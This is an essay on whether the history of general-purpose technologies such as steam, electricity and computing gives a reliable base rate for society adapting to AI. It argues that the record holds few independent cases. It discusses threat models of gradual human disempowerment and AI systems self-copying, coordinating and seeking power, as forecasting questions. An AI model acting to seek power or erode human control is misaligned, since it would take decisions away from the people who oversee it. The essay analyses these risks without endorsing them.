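# Small samples and non-independent cases in base rates from technology history

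## What it means to read a base rate off past technologies

A base rate is the share of past cases of a given kind that had a given outcome. Forecasters use it as a starting estimate for the next case, before they consider what is specific to that case. In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), the past cases are often earlier technologies such as steam power, electricity and the computer, and the outcome is that society adapted to them. In its simplest form, the argument is that societies adapted to past major technologies and AI is another one, so society will probably adapt to AI too.

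People use the argument against several worries about AI. The worry here is that AI could gradually take influence away from people, without any revolt by machines, as firms and governments come to need human work and consent less. Writers on AI safety call this gradual disempowerment. Nobody can run an experiment on it with whole societies, so people argue from the history of technology, which provides a few dozen cases at most. What those cases can support depends on their number and on how closely their outcomes were tied to one another.

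### The optimistic argument

The economics writer Kishtainy (2025) gives a careful recent version of the argument from past technologies in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, an essay for an International Monetary Fund magazine. Kishtainy reasons that if machines steadily destroyed work, two hundred years of new machines would have left ever fewer people doing ever fewer jobs, which has not happened. The essay explains this using two effects described by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. New technology takes over tasks that workers used to do (the displacement effect), but it also creates tasks at which people have the advantage over machines (the reinstatement effect). The reinstatement effect created jobs for telephone operators, machine technicians and software designers in the 19th and 20th centuries.

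The same essay also contains much that is discouraging for an optimist. In the early decades of the Industrial Revolution, output per worker rose while real wages stagnated, and wages began to follow productivity only after the middle of the 19th century. Hand-loom weavers in Manchester, undercut by the power loom, survived on collapsing pay and 18-hour days. Real wages in many leading economies have again been flat since the late 20th century. In this account, adaptation took generations, and Kishtainy thinks governments will have to steer AI if most people are to share in the gains. More hopefully, Kishtainy infers that societies have become better at putting new technologies to use, because steam brought its productivity gains only after 1830, while computers and modern communications brought theirs much more quickly.

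The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, makes a blunter claim in its essay *General-Purpose Technologies Are Key To Unleashing Economic Growth*. It says the changes that general-purpose technologies set off run "toward progress", despite an economic and human toll.

Both essays are mainly about jobs, investment and living standards, while gradual disempowerment is about who makes decisions. A country could have high incomes and very little human say in how it is run, so a long rise in living standards does not by itself refute the claim of gradual disempowerment. An optimist who wants to refute it has to check the historical record for whether people kept control. Here, a technology transition is the period in which a society takes up a major technology and its institutions adjust. It counts as a failure if it ends in a lasting loss of human control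 over the main institutions. The optimistic argument assumes a clean record, meaning that no past transition was a failure.

### Base rates, reference classes and independence

Suppose a commuter's morning train was late on 6 of the last 60 working days. The base rate of lateness is 10 per cent, which is a sensible estimate for tomorrow without further information. The 60 days are the reference class, the set of past cases from which the base rate comes. Now suppose that snow fell on five of those days and the train was late on four of the five. If snow is forecast for tomorrow, the class of snowy days gives a base rate of 80 per cent. But narrowing a reference class usually leaves fewer cases, and with only five, one odd morning could have shifted the figure by 20 percentage points.

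A forecaster faces the same choice with AI. The class of all inventions would supply thousands of cases, most of them about as threatening as a better bread oven. Kishtainy uses the oven to explain the narrower class that optimists prefer: it makes bakers more effective and leaves the rest of the economy alone, whereas a general-purpose technology has uses nearly everywhere. More exactly, a general-purpose technology is one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving, and that makes many other inventions possible. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, spell this out as six characteristics. Such a technology

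- develops together with a cluster of technologies that support it;
- enables further inventions that would otherwise be impossible or too expensive;
- counts among those inventions some that transform society, politics or the economy;
- has no close substitutes;
- has a wide array of applications;
- starts out crude and grows more complex.

The felt-tipped pen, which a critic had offered as an awkward example of a technology with many purposes, does not count as a general-purpose technology because other writing tools can replace it. Electricity meets every criterion. Kishtainy thinks AI probably does too, which would put it in the same reference class as steam.

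The number of cases in a class matters, but so does whether they are independent. Two outcomes are independent if learning one does not change the probability of the other. If a commuter asks twenty fellow passengers whether this morning's train was late, all twenty answers describe the same event, so they count as one observation. Dependence can also be milder. If a signal fault lasts from Monday to Wednesday and makes three trains late, those delays provide less evidence about next month than three delays from unrelated causes would.

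A record with no failures can be much weaker evidence of low risk when the cases are not independent. Suppose every technology transition carried a 10 per cent risk of failure. The chance that 24 independent transitions all succeeded would be 0.9 to the power of 24, or about 8 per cent, so a clean record would be fairly good evidence that the true risk was lower. Now suppose the 24 fell into three independent groups. Transitions within a group share an era, a region or institutions, so their outcomes tend to agree, and in the extreme case they all succeed or fail together. The chance of a clean record would then be 0.9 cubed, or about 73 per cent, so a clean record would be only weak evidence that the true risk was lower.

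Statisticians express the information lost when cases are dependent as an effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would give as much information. The psychologist Jonathan Baron gave an example on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog. He was discussing a study of social inequality and the gap between girls and boys in mathematics, which relied on correlations across 35 countries. Many of the countries were northern European and had similar geography, history and culture. Baron remarked that if 35 countries fall into three groups of very similar countries, they count as about three. Similarly, a sample of all the countries in Europe and Africa would be, for practical purposes, a sample of two.

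In Baron's example, the effective sample size is at least three if the groups are independent of one another, and it is that small only if the countries within each group are practically interchangeable. If the countries within a group are only partly alike, the effective sample size is between three and 35, and there are formulas for calculating it once we know how strongly the members agree. Gelman suggested a statistical model with separate terms for the group and the country, but added that this would not solve the whole problem, since the answer still depends on how one specifies the model.

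### The list of Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar

The best-known count of general-purpose technologies comes from *Economic Transformations*, a 2005 book by the economists Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar on the technological revolutions that transformed the West over the last 10,000 years. People usually quote the number as 24, but versions of the list differ. One that is easy to find online includes money, omits the heavy plough and ends with AI, which can't count as a past success when the question is how AI will turn out.

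Lipsey, who co-wrote the book, restated its list two years later in a keynote address, *Technological Transformation, IPRs and Second Best Theory* (2007). He dated each technology by when it came into common use in the West rather than when it was invented. The list has 25 entries, although the numbering stops at 24 because biotechnology and nanotechnology are both numbered 24. There is some reason to leave out the heavy plough, which would bring the total to 24. Lipsey concedes that it lacks the multiple uses of the others, and he includes it because it transformed agriculture when farming was possibly 95 per cent of the economy.

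The following table sorts the 25 entries by era. Lipsey does not date the plough or name any places of origin, so the plough's medieval date and the last column come from general history.

| Common use in the West | Technologies | Entries | Where they first spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9000–7000 BC | Domestication of plants, domestication of animals, smelting of ore | 3 | Mainly the Near East |
| 4000–1200 BC | Wheel, writing, bronze, iron | 4 | Mainly the Near East |
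| Middle Ages | Heavy plough, water wheel | 2 | Europe and the Mediterranean |
| 15th–16th century | Three-masted sailing ship, printing | 2 | Western Europe (printing earlier in East Asia) |
| Late 18th to mid 19th century | Steam engine, factory system, railway, iron steamship | 4 | Britain |
| Late 19th century | Internal combustion engine, dynamo | 2 | Western Europe and the United States |
| 20th century | Motor vehicle, airplane, mass production, computer, lean production, Internet, biotechnology | 7 | United States and western Europe; lean production in Japan |
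| 21st century | Nanotechnology | 1 | Not yet in common use in 2007 |

Lipsey's list covers some 11,000 years, but 14 of its 25 entries fall after 1750, and seven fall in a single century. The 14 drop to 12 if nanotechnology, which was still a prediction when Lipsey listed it, is left out and the computer and the Internet are counted as one technology. According to a footnote, later work had already merged those two into "programmable computing networks". All twelve except lean production, Toyota's method of manufacturing with minimal stock and waste, spread first in western Europe or the United States.

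The later entries also grew out of one another. The railway and the iron steamship used the steam engine, and the factory system, which began with water power, expanded with steam. The motor vehicle and the airplane needed the internal combustion engine. According to Lipsey, the assembly line needed electricity and could never have worked in a steam-driven factory. Bekar and colleagues trace the Internet to the computer and the computer to electricity, and add that computers and electricity also enable biotechnology and nanotechnology. Some links reach much further back, such as the one between the three-masted ship and electric power, which are four centuries apart on the list. When Columbus crossed the Atlantic, the navigators found their compasses drifting away from true north, which drew attention to magnetism. William Gilbert's treatise of 1600 made a science of magnetism, and that science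 was an early step towards the dynamo.

Lipsey traces the sequence to a common root in Western science, particularly Newtonian mechanics, which self-governing universities had protected and passed on. None of this measures the dependence that matters for the forecast's base rate, which is whether the technologies' outcomes, success or failure, tended to agree. Two technologies can share an ancestor and still have separate social consequences. But a common ancestry, a common region and overlapping dates are the sort of thing that would make outcomes agree, as shared history did for Baron's northern European countries.

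A longer list might help, and scholars have proposed additions. Ruttan (2008), in *General Purpose Technology, Revolutionary Technology, and Technological Maturity*, counts nuclear power, vaccines and plant breeding, none of which is on Lipsey's list. Nuclear power would be an important addition for anyone looking for failures, because it draws on the same science as nuclear weapons, which could have caused a very large one. Cave, Waterson and Battisti (2023), in *Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure*, include Britain's penny post of 1840 and computer-controlled machine tools. They also reject the requirement that a technology have no substitutes, because gas and electricity competed hard for British households in the 1930s. Mokyr (2006), reviewing Lipsey's book, asked why ships and printing presses should qualify when the screw and the ball-bearing do not, and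 doubted whether "factory production" was a technique at all.

At the other extreme, some economists recognise only two or three general-purpose technologies since the Industrial Revolution, namely steam, electrification and, more contentiously, information technology. Bekar and colleagues prefer the broad class, and one main reason is that they want to study how overlapping general-purpose technologies interact. That makes sense for an economist studying growth, but it gives a forecaster reason for caution, because the cases that lengthen the list are largely ones that depend on those already there.

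Easy cases can also inflate the record of successful adaptations. The laser meets all six criteria, as Bekar and colleagues point out, but it required no great social adjustment because it fitted into the existing economy. Counting it as a success would add a case where society had little to adapt to.

The word "adapted" is at least as ambiguous as the list. In Lipsey's account, bronze let large armies in Mesopotamia surround and destroy small ones. Multi-city empires followed, and over a couple of centuries kings replaced priests as rulers, though humans stayed in control throughout. The three-masted ship made global trade possible and, as Bekar and colleagues record, also European colonialism and a trade in slaves from West Africa. Few descendants of the people who were colonized or enslaved would call that a success, although it did not cause a lasting loss of human control.

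Scholars therefore disagree about which technologies belong on the list and what counts as a society adapting to one. Here we take a list and a definition as given and ask what we could prove from them.

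## The view that the record deserves substantial weight

People who give the record of past technologies a lot of weight often begin by arguing that stories are a bad way to predict the future. The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt (2023) argued in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* that most stories are too specific to be probable, and that they follow a short chain of causes when real events have many. Most competitive forecasters therefore start from a reference class. Someone who works this way can still conclude that AI is dangerous, but has to say which feature of AI makes it an exception to the record.

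### Slow diffusion and continuous institutions

The best-known statement of the view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can keep control of, and that it will spread through society much as earlier general-purpose technologies did. The word does not mean minor, since they put electricity and the internet in the same category. They assume that AI resembles those technologies closely enough for established patterns to hold, "in the absence of specific evidence to the contrary".

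Their main argument is that a sudden advance in methods need not cause a sudden change in the economy, because a method affects the economy in stages, each with its own speed limit. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, and developers then build products on it. People and firms decide whether to use the products, and use gradually spreads through society, which can require new kinds of organisation, new norms and new laws.

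Electrification is their chief historical example. The economic historian Paul David found that electricity barely showed in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station. Factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned whole factories around the production line. They then had to change how they organised, hired and trained workers.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread even more slowly where mistakes can cause serious harm. The software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which revealed the answer during testing but was no help with new patients. Driverless cars took more than two decades to develop because each round of testing on real roads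 had to be safe enough to permit the next.

The essay also argues from history for continuity of institutions. American steamboat, mining, meatpacking and aviation companies once competed by cutting corners on safety. Regulators ended this by making companies bear the costs of their poor safety. Narayanan and Kapoor think the same is happening with driverless cars, where the aggressive Cruise lost its licence and the more cautious Waymo pulled ahead. They also predict that a growing share of human work will consist of specifying and overseeing what AI systems do, much as factory workers moved from manual labour to running machines. They leave military AI out of their analysis.

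Narayanan and Kapoor later reduced the thesis to a claim about causes in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). They argued that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, and that the long path from a new capability to its social effects gives people many chances to intervene. They also warned against confusing deployment with diffusion. A company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but people take much longer to change how they work. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 per cent of its users used one on any given day.

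That figure is old by the standards of AI, and newer counts of users suggest faster adoption. The writer Jim Shimabukuro (2026), citing Stanford University's AI Index, reports that generative AI reached 53 per cent of adults within three years of ChatGPT's launch, sooner than the personal computer or the internet did. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to a similar, earlier comparison because it ignored hours of use and the high price of a computer. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. The objection is fair, but the claim of slow diffusion now depends on how intensively people use AI, which is harder to measure than how many people use it.

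Slow diffusion is only partly reassuring to anyone worried about gradual disempowerment. It gives voters and regulators time to respond, but people could still lose influence over the decades the technology takes to spread. Narayanan and Kapoor list concentration of power, democratic backsliding and mass surveillance among the harms that normal AI could bring. They think these harms are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence but are still extremely serious.

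### Technology in the record of catastrophes

One of the clearest arguments from the record is in Steinhardt's essay on sudden disasters, which argues that people have developed many technologies and none has caused a catastrophe. A catastrophe here is an event that kills at least 1 per cent of the world's population within a decade.

Steinhardt looked for such events by combining Wikipedia's lists of major wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters, and slavery and other forced labour. He divided each death toll by the world population when the event began. He first kept every event that killed at least 0.1 per cent of humanity over any length of time, then applied the stricter definition.

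| Type of event | Killed at least 0.1% of humanity | Killed at least 1% in under ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Wars | 33 | 5 |
| Famines | 28 | 8 |
| Epidemics | 15 | 4 |
| Forced labour | 6 | 0 |
| Natural disasters | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 85 | 17 |

Eleven of the 17 have happened since 1500, which gives a base rate of about 2 per cent a year. Steinhardt counts from 1500 because earlier events probably went unrecorded more often. Among events this large, those ten times as deadly are about a tenth as frequent. A catastrophe that kills 10 per cent of humanity therefore has a probability of about 0.2 per cent a year, or 5 per cent over 25 years.

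Steinhardt also looked at technological disasters, but their death tolls were much smaller. He concludes that the mere presence of a new technology cannot raise the risk far above the base rate, and he counts this in AI's favour. But he then looks for what the causes of past human catastrophes and of other species' extinctions have in common. Many were self-replicating organisms that their victims had not adapted to, or coordinated groups of people seeking land, resources or power. AI systems can copy themselves, developers could train them to coordinate, and they may seek power. Few other technologies share those properties, so Steinhardt expects AI to add 10 percentage points to the base rate of 5 per cent, tripling it to 15 per cent.

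The finding about technology depends on how one classifies causes. The table attributes war deaths to war, whatever weapons the armies used, so technologies that made wars deadlier do not appear in it. Steinhardt accepts that a large nuclear war would change the finding. The table also measures only deaths, which makes the finding less relevant to gradual disempowerment, since a society could lose control of its government and economy without an unusual number of deaths.

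### Jobs since the Industrial Revolution

The most detailed evidence is about work. *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market* (Deming, Ong and Summers, 2024) measures how fast the mix of American occupations has changed since 1880. It uses census data up to 2000 and large annual surveys after that, and sorts workers aged 18 to 64 into 20 occupational groups that are roughly comparable over time.

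Their measure, which they call churn, adds up the changes in every group's share of employment over a decade, counting both gains and losses as positive. Between 2012 and 2022, for example, sales occupations fell from 10.8 to 9.1 per cent of employment and business occupations rose from 4.4 to 5.8 per cent, adding 1.7 and 1.4 percentage points to the decade's churn.

The years from 1990 to 2017 were the calmest since 1880, despite the spread of computers and the internet. The most turbulent period was 1940 to 1970, when farming's share of employment fell by more than 13 percentage points and transport's fell from 15 to 8 per cent as Americans switched from railways to cars. Since 1880, professional occupations have grown from under 10 per cent of jobs to about 45 per cent in 2024. Farming's share fell from more than 40 per cent in 1880 to about 3 per cent in 1970, but by only about four percentage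 points a decade.

Deming and colleagues also describe two false alarms. In 1964, a commission set up by President Johnson recommended a guaranteed minimum income to support workers through an expected wave of automation. That wave never came, and a considerably larger share of Americans has a job now than in 1964. In 2017, a much-cited study estimated that computers could soon replace nearly half of American jobs, but the 2010s were one of the calmest decades on record for the labor market up to the pandemic.

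The study has limits as a guide to AI. The churn measure leaves out the upheaval of moving from a farm to a city, and mass immigration and women's entry into paid work changed the labour market at the same time as technology did. The calm has also ended, with churn higher between 2010 and 2022 than in any period since the 1970s, and retail sales lost a quarter of its share of employment in a decade. Deming and colleagues could not tell whether these changes were a temporary effect of the pandemic or an early sign of disruption by AI, and their data stop in early 2024.

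Kishtainy takes the argument further back, observing that two centuries of new machines did not bring ever-rising unemployment. According to The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* (2026), the number of people in work in Britain grew from 4.5 million in 1760 to 12 million in 1860, and unemployment generally stayed modest. The newspaper also disputes part of the gloomier side of Kishtainy's account, arguing that wages grew slowly early in the Industrial Revolution but no more slowly than in the half-century before it.

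Kishtainy also considers whether AI could end the pattern by learning to improve itself until people had no new tasks to move into. The economist William Nordhaus devised tests for whether an economy is approaching that point, and found that most were far from being met. Kishtainy attributes this to how much of the economy is physical, since AI would have to learn to poach eggs, cut hair and soothe crying toddlers. This is a reason to expect that people will still have work, but it doesn't give a reason to expect that they will keep their influence.

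### Whether "AI is different" can be tested

The usual reply to this evidence is that AI is different. AgentMa (2026), in the pseudonymous essay *But AI is Different*, objects to how easily people use that reply. If someone argues that people have controlled coerced populations for millennia and so could control AI systems, the answer is that a superintelligence would be more capable than any slave and have more alien goals. If someone points out that humans and chimpanzees do not strictly maximise any goal, so there is little reason to expect AI to, the answer is that a sufficiently intelligent system would find ways to do so that we cannot foresee. Both answers rely on a hypothetical future system so powerful that the comparison no longer holds.

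AgentMa calls this premise self-sealing. It places superintelligence outside every historical sample and assumes that enough intelligence removes any bottleneck. Because nobody has specified the system, proponents can say it differs from past cases in whatever way suits their argument. No observation of present-day AI could count against the premise. AgentMa thinks this explains why well-informed people who share the same facts can put the risk at anything from 1 to 50 per cent. Farrell and Shalizi (2026) make a similar complaint in *AI as Social Technology* about writers who treat advanced AI as an alkahest, the alchemists' universal solvent, that will dissolve human institutions.

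AgentMa adds that purely conceptual predictions about society have a poor record. In an example borrowed from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Russian revolutionaries argued over whether Russia was unique or subject to universal laws of development, and missed what we now think matters more for economic development, such as dispersed knowledge and voluntary exchange. Scholars still disagree about what ended slavery, even though they have the archives. AgentMa infers that purely conceptual reasoning about an unprecedented system should do even worse.

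One commenter, Vivek S, agreed that history is a good guide to how AI will spread through the economy. But he doubted that we can conclude AI won't automate all human-level cognitive work from the fact that electricity and television didn't, since AI has a much clearer mechanism for doing so. He saw no good alternative to conceptual argument on disempowerment. A commenter under the Substack copy of *But AI is Different*, who claimed to be an autonomous AI agent called Luci, argued that AgentMa's doubts apply in both directions, because if we know too little to exempt AI from a reference class, we also know too little to put it in one with confidence.

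AgentMa's complaint is strongest against people who will not say what would change their minds. Steinhardt drew a list of dangerous properties from history and asked whether AI has them. The complaint does not apply to him, because researchers can check whether AI systems copy themselves, coordinate or seek power.

The same demand applies to optimists. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their guide that a breakthrough tomorrow should not make anyone more sceptical of their thesis, because the thesis concerns social effects rather than capabilities. But they accept that it is more likely to be wrong if AI systems become able to improve themselves repeatedly. According to a commenter in the forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan also said he would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026.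 Companies now sell assistants of roughly that kind, so people can apply that test.

### Whether AI risk has a reference class

Narayanan and Kapoor seem inconsistent. They use past technologies as a guide to AI, but in the same essay they say there is no useful reference class for AI risk, a claim they had defended at length a year earlier in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024).

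Narayanan and Kapoor argue that reference classes vary in quality. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and a different choice of data might change the answer by 20 per cent. Political events are harder to estimate. When Greece seemed likely to leave the euro in 2015, a forecaster could have classed it with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. The risk of human extinction caused by AI is much harder still to estimate. People have tried using extinct animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps with the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will develop superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

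The two positions are compatible because they concern different outcomes. Every past general-purpose technology spread at some speed and changed some jobs, so each is a case to learn from on those questions. None wiped out humanity, and none was a superintelligence that people might have lost control of. Narayanan and Kapoor also use history for a different purpose from the one they criticise. They reject a numerical probability of extinction as grounds for government policy, particularly for restricting AI, but they accept that past technologies offer qualitative lessons, and they approve of forecasting AI's economic effects and progress on particular tasks.

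But an optimist who accepts this reconciliation must also accept that, if there is no reference class for extinction, nobody can use the clean record to show that its probability is low. Narayanan and Kapoor's reassurance about safety is mostly based on a different argument, that people can monitor AI systems, audit them and limit what they have access to, as they already do with other software. In the guide they point out that this argument is largely separate from their economic one, so a reader can accept that AI will spread slowly and still doubt that people will control it.

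A commenter on the 2024 essay asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could be confident, with so much uncertainty, that restricting AI was unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. They had placed the burden of evidence on those who want restrictions. That may be a good principle for a liberal democracy, but it is not evidence about the size of the risk.

Gradual disempowerment has more precedent than human extinction but less than the spread of a technology. Groups of people have often lost control of institutions to other groups, but these cases are only partial precedents. If the record is clean, it contains no example of gradual disempowerment itself.

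### Strong evidence on jobs, thin evidence on control

The weight the record deserves therefore depends on the question. There are direct measurements of how technologies spread. By 1830 Britain had only about 160,000 horsepower in use, according to The Economist. Deming and colleagues report that 3 per cent of American homes had electric lighting in 1899, twenty years after Edison's light bulb, and that only half of factory capacity ran on electricity in the early 1920s. Anyone who expects AI to reorganise most of the economy within a few years needs strong evidence to set against figures like these. The same is true of jobs, where the American data cover 140 years.

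Nobody in this debate offers a comparable series on whether people kept control of their institutions. A census shows how many clerks a country has, but not whose decisions they carry out or whether they could refuse. In Narayanan and Kapoor's examples, from steamboats to aviation, governments made companies safer, and people ran both. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that social media went less well, because its harms are hard to trace to a particular product and regulators were slow to act. On control, the optimist's evidence is mainly the count of past transitions that did not end in failure, and the value of that count depends on how many of the transitions were independent.

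## The view that the record holds too few independent cases

Someone can agree that AI belongs in the same reference class as steam and electricity and still think the class contains too few cases to forecast from. David Manheim (2026) argues this in *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. Manheim grants Narayanan and Kapoor's description of AI as a normal technology but objects to what they infer from it.

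Most of the essay is about the people who lived through past transitions. Farming produced more food, but by Manheim's account it also led to roughly ten thousand years of worse health and shorter lives. Industrialization made goods cheap for consumers, but mortality in British towns rose in the mid-19th century, especially among children. Manheim does not dispute the long-run benefits, and he names vaccines, sanitation and infection control as advances that did good from the start. To find cases beyond farming and industry, he asked ChatGPT to name the five largest technological transformations in history and to say whether each could have been a net loss for most of the people it first affected. It listed agriculture, writing, iron-working, the fossil-fuel industrial revolution, and a combined case of electricity, computing and telecommunications.

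Manheim admits that his question was leading and that ChatGPT knew his earlier work, so the answers are weak evidence that transitions begin badly. The list merges the dynamo, the computer and the Internet into one entry, while Lipsey gives each its own. Both ways of dividing the history are defensible, but Lipsey's yields 25 cases and this one yields five.

Manheim writes that even if past revolutions are the right reference class, they are so few and so varied that "our views about what is changing could easily overwhelm the base rate". A clean record is impressive if Lipsey's 25 entries amount to roughly 25 independent cases, but much less so if they amount to about five.

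### Tylor's survey and Galton's objection

Anthropologists ran into the same difficulty in the 19th century. Edward Tylor hoped to show that scholars could study social institutions by counting. In *On a Method of Investigating the Development of Institutions* (1889), which he read to the Anthropological Institute in London in 1888, he tabulated the marriage and descent rules of about 350 peoples and looked for customs that occurred together more often than chance would explain. He called these connections "adhesions".

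One of the customs, found among just over thirty peoples, was naming a parent after a child. The Bechuana of southern Africa, for example, called the missionary Moffat "Ra-Mary", the father of Mary. Another custom forbade a husband and his wife's relatives to look at or speak to one another. Tylor found this rule among 53 peoples, about 15 per cent of the total, eight of whom also applied it to the wife and her husband's relatives. If the two customs were unrelated, about 15 per cent of the peoples who named parents after children, or four or five of them, would also have had the avoidance rule. Tylor expected four but counted fourteen. He took coincidences like this as signs of causes that acted on the whole of mankind.

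The statistician Francis Galton, who was in the audience, asked how far the customs of the different peoples were independent (*Discussion on 'On a method of investigating the development of institutions'*, 1889). Some tribes might have taken their customs from a common source, which would make them "duplicate copies of the same original". If ten of Tylor's fourteen peoples had copied both customs from one neighbour, for instance, he would have had about five separate cases, not far from the number expected by chance.

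*Parasites and politics* notes that Darwin had seen a similar problem with species, since two traits can occur together in many species just because one ancestor had both. *Computational Typology* (2025) describes the problem in linguistics, where languages can share a feature because they inherited it from a common ancestor or because their speakers lived near each other. A linguist therefore cannot treat each language as a separate test of a general rule.

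The anthropologist Raoul Naroll helped to establish the name "Galton's problem". His *Two Solutions to Galton's Problem* (1961) distinguished functional associations, in which one custom tends to go with another wherever it occurs, from historical ones, in which the two merely spread together. Many real associations are a mixture. The optimistic argument about technology relies on something like a functional explanation, that past transitions went well because societies in general are good at adapting. The historical alternative is that many of the good outcomes are linked, because the transitions happened at the same time, under the same institutions or in the same line of inventions.

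### Overlap in time

Lipsey's list has separate entries for the dynamo, the internal combustion engine, the motor vehicle and mass production, and by the 1950s most Americans lived with all four. Tractors had helped to push people off the land, and many of them had found work in electrified factories, some of which made cars on assembly lines. A historian who wants to know whether American society adapted to electricity will look at the wages, elections, courts and life expectancy of the time, and will have to look at the same evidence to answer that question about the internal combustion engine.

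The United States had both the engine and the dynamo, so nobody can observe how either transition would have gone there without the other. Cave and colleagues had this problem when they tried to assess the impact of five general-purpose technologies, because they often had no suitable base case for comparison.

Transitions also lack clear start and end dates. Bekar and colleagues are sure that the electronic computer was not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and was one by 1990, but they accept that the date of the change is debatable. If the start of a transition is uncertain by decades, a forecaster can hardly tell which transition a particular crisis or reform belongs to.

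How much the overlap matters depends on the outcome being forecast. Each technology has its own adoption curve, so a forecaster can compare how quickly households got electric light with how quickly they got cars. But a lasting loss of human control over the main institutions would happen to a whole society. Because the United States had no such loss in the 1950s, every transition then under way there counts as a success, and a single loss would have made them all failures. The overlap therefore weakens the evidence about control the most, and that evidence was already much more limited than the evidence about jobs.

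In an exchange under Manheim's essay, a reader compared death rates in the Second World War with those in farming societies and doubted that wars had become worse after industrialisation. Manheim replied that the industrial era would look worse if there had been a third world war. Avoiding that war counts as one case, whatever combination of luck and judgement prevented it. A large nuclear war in the 1960s would have worsened the records of electricity, the engine, the airplane and mass production all at once.

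Economists who study growth also often think in eras. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1995), in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, which seems to have introduced the term "general purpose technology", wrote that a few key technologies appear to drive whole eras of progress. They suggested the steam engine and the electric motor as past examples, and semiconductors and computers as examples from their own time. If they are right, the number of eras is a better guide than the number of technologies to how many separate outcomes the record contains.

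### Shared institutions

The well-documented cases also come from very few places. Vickers and Ziebarth (2019) examined three technological revolutions in *Lessons for Today from Past Periods of Rapid Technological Change*, a United Nations working paper, and acknowledge that they mainly discuss developed countries. The following table lists their three periods beside the entries on Lipsey's list from roughly the same years.

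| Period | Dates | Where Vickers and Ziebarth looked | Entries on Lipsey's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Industrial Revolution | 1770–1830 | Britain | Steam engine, factory system |
| Second Industrial Revolution | 1860–1930 | United States | Internal combustion engine, dynamo, motor vehicle, airplane, mass production |
| Information and communications revolution | 1970–2000 | Western countries | Computer, lean production, Internet, biotechnology |

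The eleven entries fall into three periods, all from Western history. Vickers and Ziebarth explain that most research covers developed countries, partly because Western data are easier to get. They add that many developing countries have not yet had their own industrial revolution, so it is too early to judge whether that transition has succeeded.

The point about developing countries also reveals a weakness separate from dependence. If a country enters the record only once its transition is complete, and people tend to call a transition complete when it has gone well, the record will contain too many successes. Adding more Western cases would not correct this. The problem affects claims about prosperity more than claims about control, because a country that has yet to industrialise has not necessarily lost human control of its institutions.

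Britain shows how one institution can affect several entries. Vickers and Ziebarth think Parliament's capacity to reorganise property rights flexibly was an important driver of growth in the First Industrial Revolution. That power could easily have turned into predation, so it needed credible limits. Without this capacity, they write, the revolution "could easily have failed", meaning economically.

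The steam engine, the factory system, the railway and the iron steamship all spread first in Britain, under the same Parliament. Railway companies needed Acts of Parliament to acquire land, so if a flexible Parliament helps explain why Britain coped with steam, it probably helps explain the railway too. In that case, the four entries are better evidence about one legislature than about how societies in general respond to new technology.

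Institutions also carry over from one transition to another. England's Old Poor Law, which dated from about 1600, helped people through bad harvests and ended up supporting workers displaced by the machines of the Industrial Revolution. Vickers and Ziebarth count US disability insurance among the most important responses to the long decline of factory employment, although legislators had not created it for that purpose.

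Societies sometimes respond to one technology by creating institutions that they later use to deal with its successors. Cave and colleagues trace the first effective antitrust laws to the railways, whose hold on transport had led to a powerful trust. American governments later used those laws against Standard Oil, the telephone company AT&T and Microsoft. When a society handles a transition with laws left over from the previous one, the two cases are not fully independent tests of its ability to adapt.

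An optimist cannot easily get more cases by counting each country separately, either. Homer (1976), in *Galton's Problem in Cross-National Research*, asked how much of the correlation between traits such as economic development and political stability comes from processes inside each country, and how much from countries borrowing from one another. Homer notes that where borrowing has a significant effect, the sample contains fewer independent cases than countries. Belgium and Bavaria opened their first steam railways in 1835 with locomotives from Stephenson's works in England. Counting them alongside Britain would add something to the record of the railway, but less than two independent cases would.

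### Descent from earlier technologies

Technologies inherit features from earlier ones, as related languages do. The railway, for example, grew out of mining. According to Cave and colleagues, the steep banks of the Tyne made canals unsuitable for the coal mines of north-east England, so men and horses pulled wagons along crude, mostly wooden rails. George Stephenson encountered stationary steam engines while working with engines at a colliery. Richard Trevithick was improving the steam engines that pumped water out of Cornish tin mines, and he put a steam engine on rails at Coalbrookdale. In 1814 Stephenson designed a locomotive with flanged wheels, which could pull far heavier loads than horses. The railway combined the mines' wagon rails and steam engines with wrought iron.

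The Internet likewise needed computers, and computers needed electricity. Bekar and colleagues call this sort of dependence "Leontief", a term from economics meaning that the whole system stops working if one component is missing. They give electricity as an example, since most of the modern technologies that run on it could not function, or even exist, without it.

Two technologies with a shared ancestor can have different social outcomes, but a new technology often inherits social adjustments as well as components. By the time railways spread, many people in Britain's industrial districts were already used to coal smoke, steam-driven machinery and factory hours, so they had less left to adjust to. The early Internet ran over telephone lines that governments already regulated, and it reached many offices that already had computers. When society has done much of the adjusting for the ancestor,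 the descendant's success is partly a copy of the ancestor's, as Galton suspected of the customs Tylor compared.

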